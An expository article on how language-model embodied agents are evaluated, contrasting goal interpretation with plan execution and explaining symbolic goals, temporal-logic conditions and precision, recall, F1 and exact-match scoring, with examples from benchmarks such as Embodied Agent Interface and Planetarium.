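# Separating goal interpretation from plan execution when evaluating language-model embodied agents

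## What does it mean to separate understanding a goal from carrying it out?

An embodied agent is a system, such as a robot, that acts in a physical environment like a kitchen or a simulated one like a virtual apartment. Researchers have recently built many such agents around large language models, the text-generating programs behind modern chatbots. The model receives an instruction in ordinary English and a description of the scene, and its output determines what the agent does.

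Researchers usually grade these agents by task success rate, the share of tasks in which the executed plan achieves the result the task's designers wanted. An agent can fail because it misread the instruction, or because it read it correctly but planned badly. Both failures lower the success rate by the same amount, though an engineer would fix them differently.

### From "serve a meal" to a final state

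One example in *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the instruction "serve a meal". Before an agent can act on this instruction, something has to turn it into conditions that a program can check. Here, the chicken must be on a plate and the plate on the table, written as ontop(chicken, plate) and ontop(plate, table). A formal statement like this is a symbolic goal, and the one that the benchmark's annotators treat as correct is the reference goal. Goal interpretation means producing a symbolic goal from the instruction and the initial scene.

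Suppose the plate starts on the counter and the chicken in a closed refrigerator. The agent now needs a route to the goal. It can list the states to reach in order: plate on the table, refrigerator open, chicken on the plate. That is subgoal decomposition. The open refrigerator is only an intermediate condition, since the agent needs it on the way and nobody asked for it. Or the agent can list the actions themselves, which is action sequencing. Using the action names from one of the benchmark's simulators, a working plan would be:

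1. RIGHT_GRASP(plate)
2. RIGHT_PLACE_ONTOP(table)
3. OPEN(refrigerator)
4. RIGHT_GRASP(chicken)
5. RIGHT_PLACE_ONTOP(plate)

The simulator carries out each action if its preconditions hold. OPEN, for instance, needs a closed refrigerator and at least one empty hand, and the agent never uses its left hand in this plan. In the final state, the chicken is on the plate, the plate is on the table and the refrigerator door is still open. A checking program compares this state with the reference goal and records a success because both of the goal's conditions are true.

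Either of two mistakes alone would make the checker record a failure. If the model leaves out OPEN, the goal is still right, but the plan stops when the agent reaches for food behind a closed door. If the model instead writes the goal as ontop(chicken, table), a mistake that Li and colleagues saw GPT-4o make, every action may run perfectly, but the chicken ends up on the bare table.

### Four combinations, two outcomes

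A model interprets a goal correctly if its symbolic goal is equivalent to the reference goal. Its plan is sound if carrying it out achieves the model's symbolic goal, even if that goal is wrong. Either can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Sound plan | Unsound plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal read rightly** | Success. | Failure: the agent never opens the refrigerator. |
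| **Goal read wrongly** | Usually failure: the chicken lands on the bare table. Success if the final state happens to satisfy the reference goal as well. | Usually failure. Success only if the planning error happens to undo the misreading. |

A task success rate doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of failure. Two agents might each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, where the first misreads the other 40 instructions and the second understands all 100 but plans 40 of them badly. A better planner could fix all of the second agent's failures, but it would only help the first carry out the wrong goals more reliably.

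An agent can also succeed after misreading the goal, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the model writes only ontop(chicken, plate) and leaves out the table. The agent passes if the plate was on the table from the start, but fails if it was on the counter.

Extra conditions are even harder to catch. Suppose the model adds open(refrigerator) to an otherwise correct goal. Any plan that satisfies this longer goal also satisfies the reference goal, so the agent passes whenever it plans correctly. But it has mistaken an intermediate step for part of what the person wanted, and would count closing the door as a failure. This error lowers the success rate only when the extra condition conflicts with the real goal or makes the task harder to plan.

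In the odd case at the bottom right of the table, the model states the wrong goal but acts correctly. For example, it might write ontop(chicken, table), because that is how people talk, and then produce actions that put the chicken on the plate. The model arguably understood the instruction and worded the goal loosely, but its goal would still fail a test of goal interpretation.

Some evaluations add an execution success rate, the share of tasks in which every action can run, whether or not the plan achieves the goal. The gap between this rate and the task success rate can include misread goals, because an agent can carry out a sound plan for the wrong goal, but it can also include other failures. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the benchmark's reference goals for 100 household activities, 53% of its plans ran to the end and 47% achieved the goal. Misread instructions cannot explain that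 six-point gap, because the model already had the correct goals.

### VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR

Those household activities come from BEHAVIOR, one of two simulators used repeatedly in this research. The other, VirtualHome, dates from 2018 and represents everyday activities as short programs. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code, places it among the early environments that focused on whether abstract activities could be turned into executable action programs. "Watch TV", for example, becomes nine lines in which a character walks to the couch, sits, finds the remote and the television, switches the television on, turns to it and watches. Other activities include petting the cat, turning on a light and washing dishes.

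BEHAVIOR followed in 2022. Its hundred activities, such as bottling fruit, cleaning sneakers and assembling gift baskets, tend to be longer, and each has a logically defined end state. The definition can cover a whole group of objects. For example, an activity might require one apple in each jar, no matter which apple goes in which jar.

According to the Embodied Agent Interface project page, the benchmark draws 338 instructions from VirtualHome, spread over 26 named tasks, with reference plans that average 8.76 steps. It draws 100 instructions from BEHAVIOR, one per task, with plans that average 14.6 steps. The ranges overlap a good deal. Installing a modem in BEHAVIOR takes three actions, while the longest VirtualHome plan has 54.

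The simulators also had different success criteria. According to Li and colleagues, BEHAVIOR compares the final state with the goal, whereas VirtualHome originally checked only that the program could run. An agent could therefore pass in VirtualHome without achieving the activity's purpose. To close this gap, Li and colleagues wrote symbolic goals for the VirtualHome instructions by hand. BEHAVIOR already had goals but lacked a suitable set of actions, so they built a symbolic simulator for it with 30 actions.

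The simulators still differ after this work. BEHAVIOR requires an agent to have a cleaning tool to clean something, while VirtualHome doesn't check for one when an agent washes something. A plan that leaves out getting the tool could pass in VirtualHome and fail in BEHAVIOR, which is one reason to be careful about comparing scores across the two.

In the benchmark's main tests, both simulators give the model the scene in words and symbols, and a command such as OPEN works in a single step once its preconditions hold. A real robot could also fail because its camera missed the plate or its gripper dropped it. Leaving those problems out makes goals and plans easier to study, but it also makes the tests less like working in an actual kitchen.

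### Different systems, different jobs for the model

A second obstacle to comparison lies in the agents themselves. "The language model controls the robot" can describe several quite different arrangements.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, which selects each action from a fixed set of skills that the robot has already learned. The language model helps choose the next skill to suit the instruction, and separate value functions score how feasible each skill is in the robot's current situation.

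*Code as Policies* (2022) gives the model more freedom by having it write a program for the robot. The program can use an object detector's output, call movement functions, and repeat or branch depending on what the robot perceives. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) draws the same contrast between selecting from predefined skills and producing the control logic as code. Both approaches go from an instruction to behavior without requiring the model to write down a symbolic goal that somebody could check beforehand.

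*LLM+P* (2023) splits the work differently. The language model translates a description of the problem into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for stating planning problems. A classical planner, a search program that contains no language model, then looks for a sequence of actions that solves the problem, and the system translates the solution back into English. This method found optimal solutions to most of the paper's benchmark problems, while language models planning alone mostly failed to produce even a workable plan.

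That result is impressive, but the language model has a much smaller job. The planner's guarantee covers only the problem in the file. If the model writes ontop(chicken, table), the planner will return a correct plan for putting the chicken on the bare table. Errors in LLM+P therefore come mainly from the translation, whereas SayCan's success rate depends on how well the system reads the instruction, chooses skills and performs them. We would learn very little from a ten-point difference between two such systems about which language model understood its instructions better.

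Even classifying the systems is difficult. In their introduction, Li and colleagues list SayCan and Code as Policies as examples of action sequencing, but a longer table in their appendix also lists both under goal interpretation, and Code as Policies under subgoal decomposition. Both classifications are defensible because a model that picks sensible actions for "serve a meal" must have interpreted the phrase somehow, but it doesn't produce a separate interpretation that can be graded.

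### Testing one step at a time

In the abstract of "Embodied Agent Interface", published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Li and colleagues criticize existing evaluations because they "tend to rely solely on a final success rate", which makes it hard to find out which ability a model lacks. They therefore propose a common format for goals, states and actions, and test four abilities separately in 18 language models.

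The meal example showed three of the four abilities: goal interpretation, subgoal decomposition and action sequencing. The fourth, transition modeling, means predicting what each action requires and what it changes. In the project page's example, soaking a rag requires that the agent is holding the rag, the sink is next to the agent and the tap is on. Afterwards, the rag is soaked.

For each ability, the language model does one step while reference data or conventional software stands in for the rest:

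- In goal interpretation, the model writes a symbolic goal and a program compares it with the reference goal. No planning takes place.
- In action sequencing, the model receives the reference goal and writes actions, which the simulator runs.
- In subgoal decomposition, the model receives the reference goal and writes a sequence of states. A search program then looks for actions that connect them.
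- In transition modeling, the model writes the preconditions and effects of actions. A program compares these with expert definitions, and a classical planner tries to reach the goal with them.

In a modular test, the model performs one step and receives reference inputs for the others. If it does badly at action sequencing, a wrong goal cannot be the cause, because the model was given the right one. When the step being tested is writing the goal, a poor goal cannot score well just because the plate was already on the table.

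The weakness of a modular test is that it supplies a reference goal, whereas in most settings, as Li and colleagues note, the agent has only the natural-language instruction. They therefore also run a pipeline test on the BEHAVIOR tasks, in which the model interprets the instruction and then plans for the goal it produced. Success is still judged against the reference goal, so a plan that puts chicken on the table, as the model intended, fails if the reference goal requires something else.

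In symbols, write *s* for the initial scene, *l* for the instruction, *g* for the reference goal and *h* for the goal that the model writes:

- Modular test of planning: (*s*, *g*) → plan, judged against *g*.
- Pipeline test: (*s*, *l*) → *h*, then (*s*, *h*) → plan, judged against *g*.

The modular and pipeline versions differ only in the goal that enters the planning step. If a model's success rate on the same tasks is lower in the pipeline version, the likely cause is its own interpretation of the instructions. However, the
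 drop doesn't count every misread goal, because an extra open(refrigerator) or a forgotten condition that was already true may not make the task fail. Finding those errors requires examining *h* itself.

A pipeline test also makes the model write down a goal and then plan from it. SayCan and Code as Policies don't do this, and a model that words its goals loosely might plan better if it still had the original instruction. A drop in performance on a pipeline test is therefore good evidence about agents that pass a written goal from one step to the next, but weaker evidence about agents that go straight from the instruction to action.

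## How is an instruction written as a goal that a program can check?

To turn an instruction and an initial scene into a symbolic goal, a model has to match the words of the instruction to objects in the scene. The benchmark's documentation page, *Goal Interpretation*, uses the instruction "Use the rag to clean the trays, the bowl, and the refrigerator", followed by a request to leave the rag next to the sink. Every object in the scene has a number, so the model has to match "the refrigerator" to fridge.97 and "the sink" to sink.82. It can then write conditions such as not stained(fridge.97) and next_to(rag.0, sink.82).

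The model must also use only the simulator's vocabulary. Li and colleagues' prompt for BEHAVIOR tasks lists the relevant objects, their possible states, and the facts that hold at the start. It allows eight words for the state of a single object (cooked, open, frozen, dusty, stained, sliced, soaked and toggled on) and a short list of relations such as inside and next to. The prompt gives one worked example, and the model must answer with only two lists, one for single objects and one for pairs, without any explanation. The list of relations printed in the paper's appendix is probably incomplete, because it omits ontop, which the reference goals need and the models clearly used.

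### Objects, predicates and three kinds of condition

The checking program represents a scene as a fixed set of objects and a collection of true-or-false facts about them. A predicate is a template for such facts. The predicate open takes one object, so the program can record whether each object is open. Ontop takes two objects in order, so ontop(plate, table) can be true while ontop(table, plate) is false. Actions change some of these true-or-false values, and the program checks a condition by looking up its current value.

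True-or-false facts can be too crude to describe partial changes. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which describes a larger successor to BEHAVIOR, gives the example of a window opened a crack. In BEHAVIOR, this changes the window from "not open" to "open" and can complete the activity, although few people would call the window open. The successor allows some predicates a third value for such cases. Li and colleagues use BEHAVIOR's original hundred activities and keep every fact true or false.

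They sort goal conditions into three types:

- A state condition concerns one object, such as toggled_on(television).
- A relation condition connects two objects, such as ontop(plate, table).
- An action condition names something the agent must do, such as touch(cat).

An action normally matters because of its result, but goals also need action conditions because some actions change nothing that the program records. In VirtualHome, for example, touching the cat changes none of the recorded facts. If the goal for "pet the cat" were next_to(character, cat), an agent could pass by walking up to the cat and standing there, so the goal has to name the touch itself. About ten of VirtualHome's actions are like this, including reading, which requires the agent to hold something readable but doesn't change the recorded facts.

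The goals in the two simulators contain very different mixes of these types. Of the 801 conditions in the VirtualHome goals, 340 are states, 299 are relations and 162 are actions. Of the 673 conditions in the BEHAVIOR goals, 520 (more than three quarters) are relations between objects, 153 are states and none are actions.

### Putting conditions in order

Most instructions need several conditions, and sometimes the order matters. Li and colleagues write their goals in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. The fragment has the usual connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", as well as the quantifiers "for all", "there exists" and "there are exactly *n*" for making claims about groups of objects. The only connective that deals with time is "then".

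These formulas are true or false of a trajectory, which is the record of a run: the initial state, the first action, the state it produced, and so on to the end. A formula without "then" holds if it is true at some step of the trajectory. "*A* then *B*" holds if someone could cut the trajectory in two so that *A* holds in the first part and *B* in the second. In symbols, with *T* for the trajectory:

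*A* then *B* is true of *T* if, for some *k*, *A* is true of *T*≤*k* and *B* is true of *T*>*k*.

Take the formula "soaked(rag) then not stained(fridge)", and suppose that the rag starts out dry in a sink with the tap running. The agent performs three actions:

| State | Action just performed | soaked(rag) | stained(fridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*0 | none | false | true |
| *s*1 | SOAK(rag) | true | true |
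| *s*2 | RIGHT_GRASP(rag) | true | true |
| *s*3 | CLEAN(fridge) | true | false |

If we cut the trajectory after *s*1, the first part contains a state with a soaked rag and the second part contains *s*3, where the refrigerator is clean, so the formula is true. Cutting after *s*0 would not work, but one successful cut is enough.

The reversed formula, "not stained(fridge) then soaked(rag)", is false. The refrigerator is clean only in *s*3, so the first part has to include *s*3, which leaves no state for the second. If the agent then puts the rag down next to the sink, this adds a state *s*4 in which the rag is still wet. A cut after *s*3 now makes the reversed formula true, even though the agent soaked the rag first. "Then" requires the second condition to hold at some point after the first holds, but the second may have become true earlier.

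The dataset's reference goal for "Watch TV" uses more of the language. Without the object numbers, it reads:

(exists *x*. LOOKAT(*x*) or WATCH(*x*)) then (ON(television) and PLUGGED_IN(television) and FACING(character, television))

The cut must be allowed to fall between an action and the state it produces. Otherwise, the reference plan would fail the goal, because its last action is WATCH. The formula is also less strict than the English instruction. Since *x* can be any object, an agent could pass by looking at the couch, switching on the television and turning towards it, without watching the television.

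The formal rule also differs from the way the benchmark checks plans. Under the rule, the conditions in the second part need to hold together at only one moment, so an agent that served a meal and immediately cleared it away would satisfy "serve a meal". But Li and colleagues check state and relation conditions in the final state, so this agent would fail.

### One instruction, thousands of acceptable goals

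The models do not get to use all of this language. In goal interpretation, Li and colleagues ask only for what they call simple goals, which consist of an ordered list of actions followed by conditions that must all hold at the end:

*a*1 then … then *a*k then (*p*1 and … and *p*m)

In BEHAVIOR, the action list is empty. A simple goal can contain a negated condition such as not stained(fridge.97), but it cannot use "or" or quantifiers, or require one state to come before another. Reference goals can do any of these. So for "Watch TV", a model must choose between LOOKAT and WATCH and name a particular object, although the reference goal allows either action and does not require a particular object.

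BEHAVIOR has the same problem on a larger scale. Take the earlier case of one apple in each jar, with two apples and two jars. The reference goal expresses this with a quantifier called forpairs, which matches apples with jars without fixing which goes where. A simple goal has to name them, and there are two ways to do it:

1. inside(apple_1, jar_1) and inside(apple_2, jar_2)
2. inside(apple_2, jar_1) and inside(apple_1, jar_2)

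Li and colleagues call each of these a goal option. Its conditions are grounded, meaning they name actual objects instead of variables. Satisfying either option makes the reference goal true, so a model that writes the second has understood the instruction as well as one that writes the first. When the reference goal has quantifiers, the scoring program must therefore accept a goal that matches any one option, even if that goal is not equivalent to the reference goal.

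The number of goal options grows quickly with the number of interchangeable objects. Three apples and three jars give 6 pairings, and seven of each give 5,040. The average BEHAVIOR task has 6.7 grounded conditions and 4,164.4 goal options. A few tasks with many interchangeable objects probably account for much of the second average. A single task with eight apples and eight jars would have 40,320 options and add about 403 to an average over 100 tasks.

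Writing one option also commits the agent to a detail that nobody asked for. If apple_2 is beside jar_2, an agent that plans for the second option will carry it past that jar to the other one. The agent takes a few extra steps but still puts the right things in the jars. VirtualHome's annotators handled a similar problem with categories, so "clothes" can mean trousers or a shirt, and "book" can mean a notebook or a novel.

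### How goals look in a planning language

PDDL, the planning language that the LLM+P system uses, is an older way to write goals. A PDDL task has two parts, a domain and a problem. The domain defines the object types, the predicates, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem lists the objects present, the initial state and the goal, which is a logical expression for the planner to make true.

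BEHAVIOR's goal language, BDDL, borrows PDDL's notation for states. According to *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the preprint that first described the simulator, BDDL leaves out actions because agents act in a physical simulation. PDDL, BDDL and simple temporal logic work about equally well for a goal like ontop(plate, table). They differ when the instruction is to touch the cat, because a goal about the final state cannot require a touch that changes nothing. Someone could rewrite the domain so that touching creates a new fact, touched(cat), but that means changing the model of the world to suit one instruction. Li and colleagues leave out action conditions when they pass goals to a PDDL planner in their transition-modeling test.

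*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which predates the Embodied Agent Interface, tested whether language models can write PDDL goals. The GPT-3.5 models it tested received a PDDL description, an English instruction and usually one example of a correct translation. The roughly 3,000 test items covered 20 types of task, some about stacking colored blocks and the rest about household scenes.

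For the household tasks, they scored each goal in two ways. A goal passed the loose test if it contained everything the instruction needed. To pass the strict test, it also had to contain nothing unnecessary. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Example instruction | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Put a sliced apple on the plate | 100 | 100 |
| Set the table for two persons | 100 | 100 |
| Move the key chain to the box with two books | 96 | 96 |
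| Move the key chain to the box with three books | 74 | 74 |
| Put the key chain on the sofa that holds a certain book, not in the box | 59 | 59 |
| Prepare a meal | 90 | 60 |
| Clean up the kitchen | 90 | 35 |

The difficulty of an instruction depended on more than its vagueness. The model always produced an acceptable goal for "Set the table for two", although it had to decide what belongs on a table. "The box with three books" is precise, but the model has to count books to find the box. Wording also affected the results. When instructions described each stack of blocks relation by relation, 98.7% of the goals passed the strict test. Only 52.2% passed when the instructions listed the blocks in order, because the model tended to reverse stacks listed from top to bottom.

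Xie and colleagues used only 20 test items for cleaning the kitchen, so the 55-point gap amounts to 11 goals that contained every required condition but also something unnecessary. This is the same kind of mistake as adding open(refrigerator) to "serve a meal".

The model also tended to treat impossible instructions as valid. When told to put two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, it made up Orange_1 and Orange_2 and put them in the goal. When the instruction called for a sliced plate, the model added a condition that the plate be sliced, although it answered "No" when asked directly whether a plate can be sliced.

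A wrong formal goal could mean that the model misunderstood the instruction or that it writes PDDL badly. Xie and colleagues tried to tell these apart by asking the model plain questions. One task was to move a key chain to the box with more books, and the model got it wrong 14 times out of 100. Their scores imply that it could identify the box with more books in 13 of those 14 cases. But when they asked which box the key chain should go into, it answered correctly in only 4 of the 14. The model gave those wrong answers in ordinary language, so trouble with PDDL cannot explain them. The evidence is limited, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, because rewording a prompt can change several things at once and a model's answers don't directly reveal what it has worked out.

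Newer models do much better on at least one kind of PDDL translation. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), who work at the company Filuta AI, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Game-testing goals differ from household instructions, so these results don't show exactly how much models have improved since 2023. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to ambiguous language and to things the domain could not represent well.

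### Instructions that the format cannot hold

One of Xie and colleagues' household instructions was to put Book5 next to Book4 without moving Book4. The model almost always produced an acceptable goal. When they removed the sentence about not moving Book4, it wrote goals that moved both books to a new place. They call these goals technically correct but possibly against the user's intentions.

Even with the second sentence, a goal about the final state can only specify where Book4 ends up. An agent could pick the book up, carry it around the room, put it back and still meet the goal. Ruling that out requires a condition that applies throughout the run.

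Linear temporal logic normally has connectives for conditions that must hold over time. "Globally", or "always", requires a condition to hold at every moment, and "until" requires it to hold up to some event, as in "keep the freezer shut until I bring the groceries in". Li and colleagues left both out. They say "then" is enough to describe every task in their benchmark and that they could add the others later.

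A simple goal cannot fully express the instruction "cook dinner, and never leave the stove on unattended". The closest it can come to the second half is to add not toggled_on(stove) to the final conditions. An agent could then leave a burner on while it tidied the bedroom, switch it off at the end and pass. Under the formal rule, the condition is even weaker, because any one moment with the stove off would satisfy it, including the moment before cooking began. The full grammar allows "not" in front of a formula containing "then", which might make it possible to express some prohibitions, but the models' simple goals cannot contain such a formula.

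So misreading an instruction like this cannot affect a score. If one model understands the warning about the stove and another ignores it, but both write the same conditions for the dinner, they get the same mark for goal interpretation. A pipeline test wouldn't separate them either, because it checks the plan against a reference goal that also lacks the warning. This doesn't make the benchmark's existing scores less accurate, since none of its tasks needs such a rule, but the scores provide no evidence about whether a model understands "never", "always" or "until", which are common in safety instructions.

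Other researchers do translate such instructions. According to *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), Lang2LTL turns navigation commands into formulas about places that a robot must visit, avoid or revisit in a particular order. *T3 Planner* (2025) covers forbidden regions and deadlines using signal temporal logic, a related language that adds time limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the formula, and people trained in formal methods check its syntax and meaning. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replace free-form writing with a series of questions that have fixed answers, partly so that translation can run on a robot with limited computing power.

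A benchmark could therefore include standing constraints, but its annotators would have to write them into the reference goals and its program would have to check every state along the way. The *Embodied Agent Interface Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, a competition built on the benchmark, still uses linear temporal logic and, like Li and colleagues, describes it as covering conditions on states and goals that extend over time.

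## How is the interpreted goal scored?

The score comes from comparing the model's goal with the reference goal, a procedure Li and colleagues set out in 2024. The result is a percentage that looks like a success rate but counts conditions rather than tasks. Later competitions, including the NeurIPS 2025 challenge described in *EAI Report*, still test goal interpretation as a separate task.

### From text to a list of conditions

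The program must first parse the model's text output. The BEHAVIOR prompt requires two lists in JSON, a common format for structured data. The "node goals" list covers single objects, and the "edge goals" list covers pairs. These names come from picturing the scene as a graph in which objects are nodes and relations are edges. VirtualHome goals have a third list for required actions.

Before scoring the goal, Li and colleagues check the model's output for what they call grammar errors. The model may leave out a bracket, so that the program cannot read the list of goal conditions, or it may name a bowl that isn't in the scene or a state, such as "sparkling", that the simulator doesn't have. They remove the faulty conditions, record them, and score the rest.

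This separates a missing bracket from a misread instruction, which is sensible because a bracket is much easier to repair. But it also means readers need the error record to interpret the score. Suppose a model writes a perfect goal and then adds a condition about the nonexistent bowl. If the program drops that condition before counting, the goal still scores 100%, even though a planner could not use it. If the model mentions the bowl instead of a real plate, the score falls because the condition about the plate is missing.

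The scoring program needs a rule for outputs it cannot read at all. Skipping those tasks would reward a model for breaking the format on difficult instructions. Counting every reference condition as missed would avoid this. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026), which trains models for goal interpretation, does not face the problem because it computes a score only if all 68 test outputs are readable.

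### Counting conditions: the dishwasher example

The program now sorts the conditions into three groups. A true positive (TP) is a condition that appears in both the model's goal and the reference goal. A false positive (FP) appears only in the model's goal, and a false negative (FN) only in the reference. From these counts it computes:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's conditions that are right
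- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference conditions that the model found
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of the two

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either one is low. A model could get perfect recall by listing every condition it can think of, but its precision would be very low, and so would its F1.

Lei and Liang give the example of "wash dishes with dishwasher", a VirtualHome instruction. Its reference goal has two states and three relations:

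- CLOSED(dishwasher)
- ON(dishwasher)
- ON(plate, dishwasher)
- ON(cup, dishwasher)
- ON(dish_soap, dishwasher)

ON has two meanings in this VirtualHome goal. With one object, it means that the object is switched on, and with two, it means that the first is on the second. The goal has no action conditions.

In one of Lei and Liang's tests, a model produced three different goals for this instruction. One matched the reference, one left out the soap, and one left out both the soap and the cup. The goal without the soap has four true positives and one false negative, so its F1 is 8/9, or 0.889. Counting only relations, it has two true positives and one false negative, which gives 4/5, or 0.800. Without the cup as well, the two scores drop to 0.750 and 0.500. The table adds three invented variations:

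| Model's goal | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Soap missing | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| Soap and cup missing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Complete, plus OPEN(dishwasher) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Soap missing, plus OPEN(dishwasher) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
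| ON(dishwasher, plate) instead of ON(plate, dishwasher) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.667 |

The agent has to open the dishwasher to load the plate, so opening it is an intermediate step. Adding this step to an otherwise complete goal lowers precision from 1 to 5/6 but does not change recall. Precision is therefore useful for detecting models that include intermediate steps in the goal, and recall for detecting models that omit goal conditions.

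The goal with OPEN has an F1 of 0.909, higher than the goal without the soap, but no agent could achieve it because it requires the dishwasher to be open and closed at the same time. If the extra condition had instead been that the character stands next to the dishwasher, the agent would still wash the dishes, but the F1 would be the same because the formula counts extra conditions regardless of their effect.

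The last row shows that writing a wrong condition in place of a right one lowers the score more than leaving the right one out. The reversed relation counts as a false positive, and the missing correct relation counts as a false negative. A model that omits uncertain conditions can therefore score higher than one that guesses. Lei and Liang also treat the required actions as a set, which has no order, so listing two actions in the wrong order would not lower the score.

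When a reference goal has several goal options, the score depends on which one the program uses. For example, if the options are the two ways to pair two apples with two jars, a correct goal has an F1 of 1 against its own pairing and 0 against the other. The fair score is the highest one across all the options, which is how Li and colleagues give partial credit to plans that achieve only some of a goal's conditions.

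### Pooled F1 is not the share of goals that are right

To combine the counts from a benchmark's hundreds of tasks, Li and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 separately for states, relations and actions, and then an overall figure. The overall figure is a micro average, so the program adds up all the true positives, false positives and false negatives before applying the formula, rather than averaging the three separate F1 scores. For the dishwasher goal without soap, the state F1 is 1.000 and the relation F1 is 0.800. Their average is 0.900, but the pooled F1 is 0.889 because there are more relations than states.

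Pooling gives more weight to common types of condition and to tasks with long goals. Most BEHAVIOR conditions are relations, so the overall BEHAVIOR score mostly measures performance on relations. If the reference goal for "pet the cat" is just touch(cat), a model that leaves it out has missed the entire point of the instruction, but adds only one false negative to the total, the same as if it had forgotten the dish soap.

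The larger problem is that a pooled F1 doesn't show how the errors are spread across tasks. Imagine two models that each interpret ten instructions, with five reference conditions per instruction, and never write an extra condition:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals with all five conditions | 0 | 8 |
| Goals with four of the five | 10 | 0 |
| Goals with none of the five | 0 | 2 |
| Conditions found | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
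| Pooled F1 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Exact match | 0% | 80% |

Exact match is the share of tasks in which the model's goal contains every reference condition and nothing else. With a perfect planner, Model B's agent would reliably succeed at eight tasks, while Model A's would succeed only when the missing condition happened to come true anyway. Judged by pooled F1 alone, the two models would look equally good at understanding instructions.

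Exact match is also easier to compare with a task success rate, since both score a task as all or nothing. Li and colleagues' results tables for goal interpretation include precision, recall and F1, but not exact match. Older work by Xie and colleagues did use exact match for PDDL goals, in a strict test that amounts to full recall and full precision on a task. Their loose test amounts to full recall alone.

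Lei and Liang provide a partial comparison on benchmark data. One version of their system had a relation F1 of 0.615 on the 68 test instructions and got the relations exactly right for 38 of them (56%). A completely correct goal also needs the right states and actions, so at most 38 goals can have been correct. If a goal had three relations and the system got each one right 60% of the time, independently, all three would be right only about 22% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher because errors cluster in certain instructions, as they do for Model B, though goals with only one or two relations would also raise it.

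Exact match also has a weakness, because one wrong condition fails the whole goal. BEHAVIOR goals have 6.7 conditions on average. A model that got each condition right 95% of the time would produce a fully correct goal for only about 71% of such tasks, assuming independent errors. A single disputable condition in the reference goal would also fail every otherwise correct answer to that task. Reporting both numbers would take no extra work, because the program already has the two lists.

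### Can a planner solve the problem?

Another way to check the model's goal is to give it to a planner and see whether the planner finds a plan. Nobody has to write a reference goal for this. The check would also catch the contradictory dishwasher goal, since no sequence of actions leaves a door both open and closed.

But a planner will also solve a sensible goal that nobody asked for, as the LLM+P example showed. Even an empty goal is solvable, by a plan with no actions. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how much this matters. They gave language models English descriptions of planning problems and asked for PDDL. Their data covers three standard test domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a gripper, and painting floor tiles. For GPT-4o, the results were:

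| Check | Outputs that pass |
|---|---|
| A program can read the PDDL | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve the problem | 94.4% |
| The problem is equivalent to the reference | 24.8% |

So about three quarters of the solvable problems were wrong by the reference. An evaluation that stopped at solvability would have reported near-perfect translation.

GPT-4o's 24.8% score depends on more than whether it understood the goal. Unlike in the Embodied Agent Interface, the model has to write the initial state as well as the goal, and an error in either makes the output wrong. Many of the errors also have little to do with meaning. The models kept adding object types in two domains that don't use them, apparently because other versions of the same domains do, and accuracy rose a great deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The models are also from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to current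 systems. The gap between the second and third checks is still a good reason not to use solvability as a measure of correctness.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their transition-modeling test. Gemini 1.5 Pro's definitions of VirtualHome actions had an F1 of only 34.1% against the expert definitions, but a planner using them found a plan for 91.9% of tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a plan may work under the model's definitions but fail in the actual environment.

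A failed check is also ambiguous, because the translation may be wrong or the problem may be too large for the planner. Zuo and colleagues found that a general planner couldn't always solve their larger problems quickly and reliably, so they built special planners for the blocks and gripper domains. Without those planners, some correct translations would have failed the check.

### Can a program tell that two goals mean the same thing?

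Comparing lists of conditions has the opposite weakness, because two goals can mean the same thing and share few conditions. In a scene with just two blocks, a model might write the goal "put b1 on b2" as only on(b1, b2). The reference might also include on-table(b2), clear(b1) (nothing is on top of b1), and arm-empty. Both goals describe the same final state, because once b1 is on b2, b2 has to be on the table and the arm has nothing left to hold. But comparing the lists gives one true positive and three false negatives, so the F1 is 0.4.

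Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recognizes such goals as equivalent. They call two planning problems equivalent if there is a one-to-one renaming of the basic facts that turns one problem into the other, including its actions, initial state and set of goal states. The algorithm assumes that both problems share the same domain file, and then works like this:

1. It turns the initial state and the goal of each problem into graphs. Every object and every stated fact becomes a node. Edges link each fact to its objects and record their order, so on(b1, b2) and on(b2, b1) look different.
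2. It checks the easy cases. If the problems have different numbers of objects, for example, they cannot be equivalent.
3. It fills in each goal with everything that must be true whenever the goal is true. This is where on(b1, b2) acquires the other three conditions.
4. It joins each initial state to its completed goal and looks for a way to pair up the objects so that the two combined graphs have the same structure.

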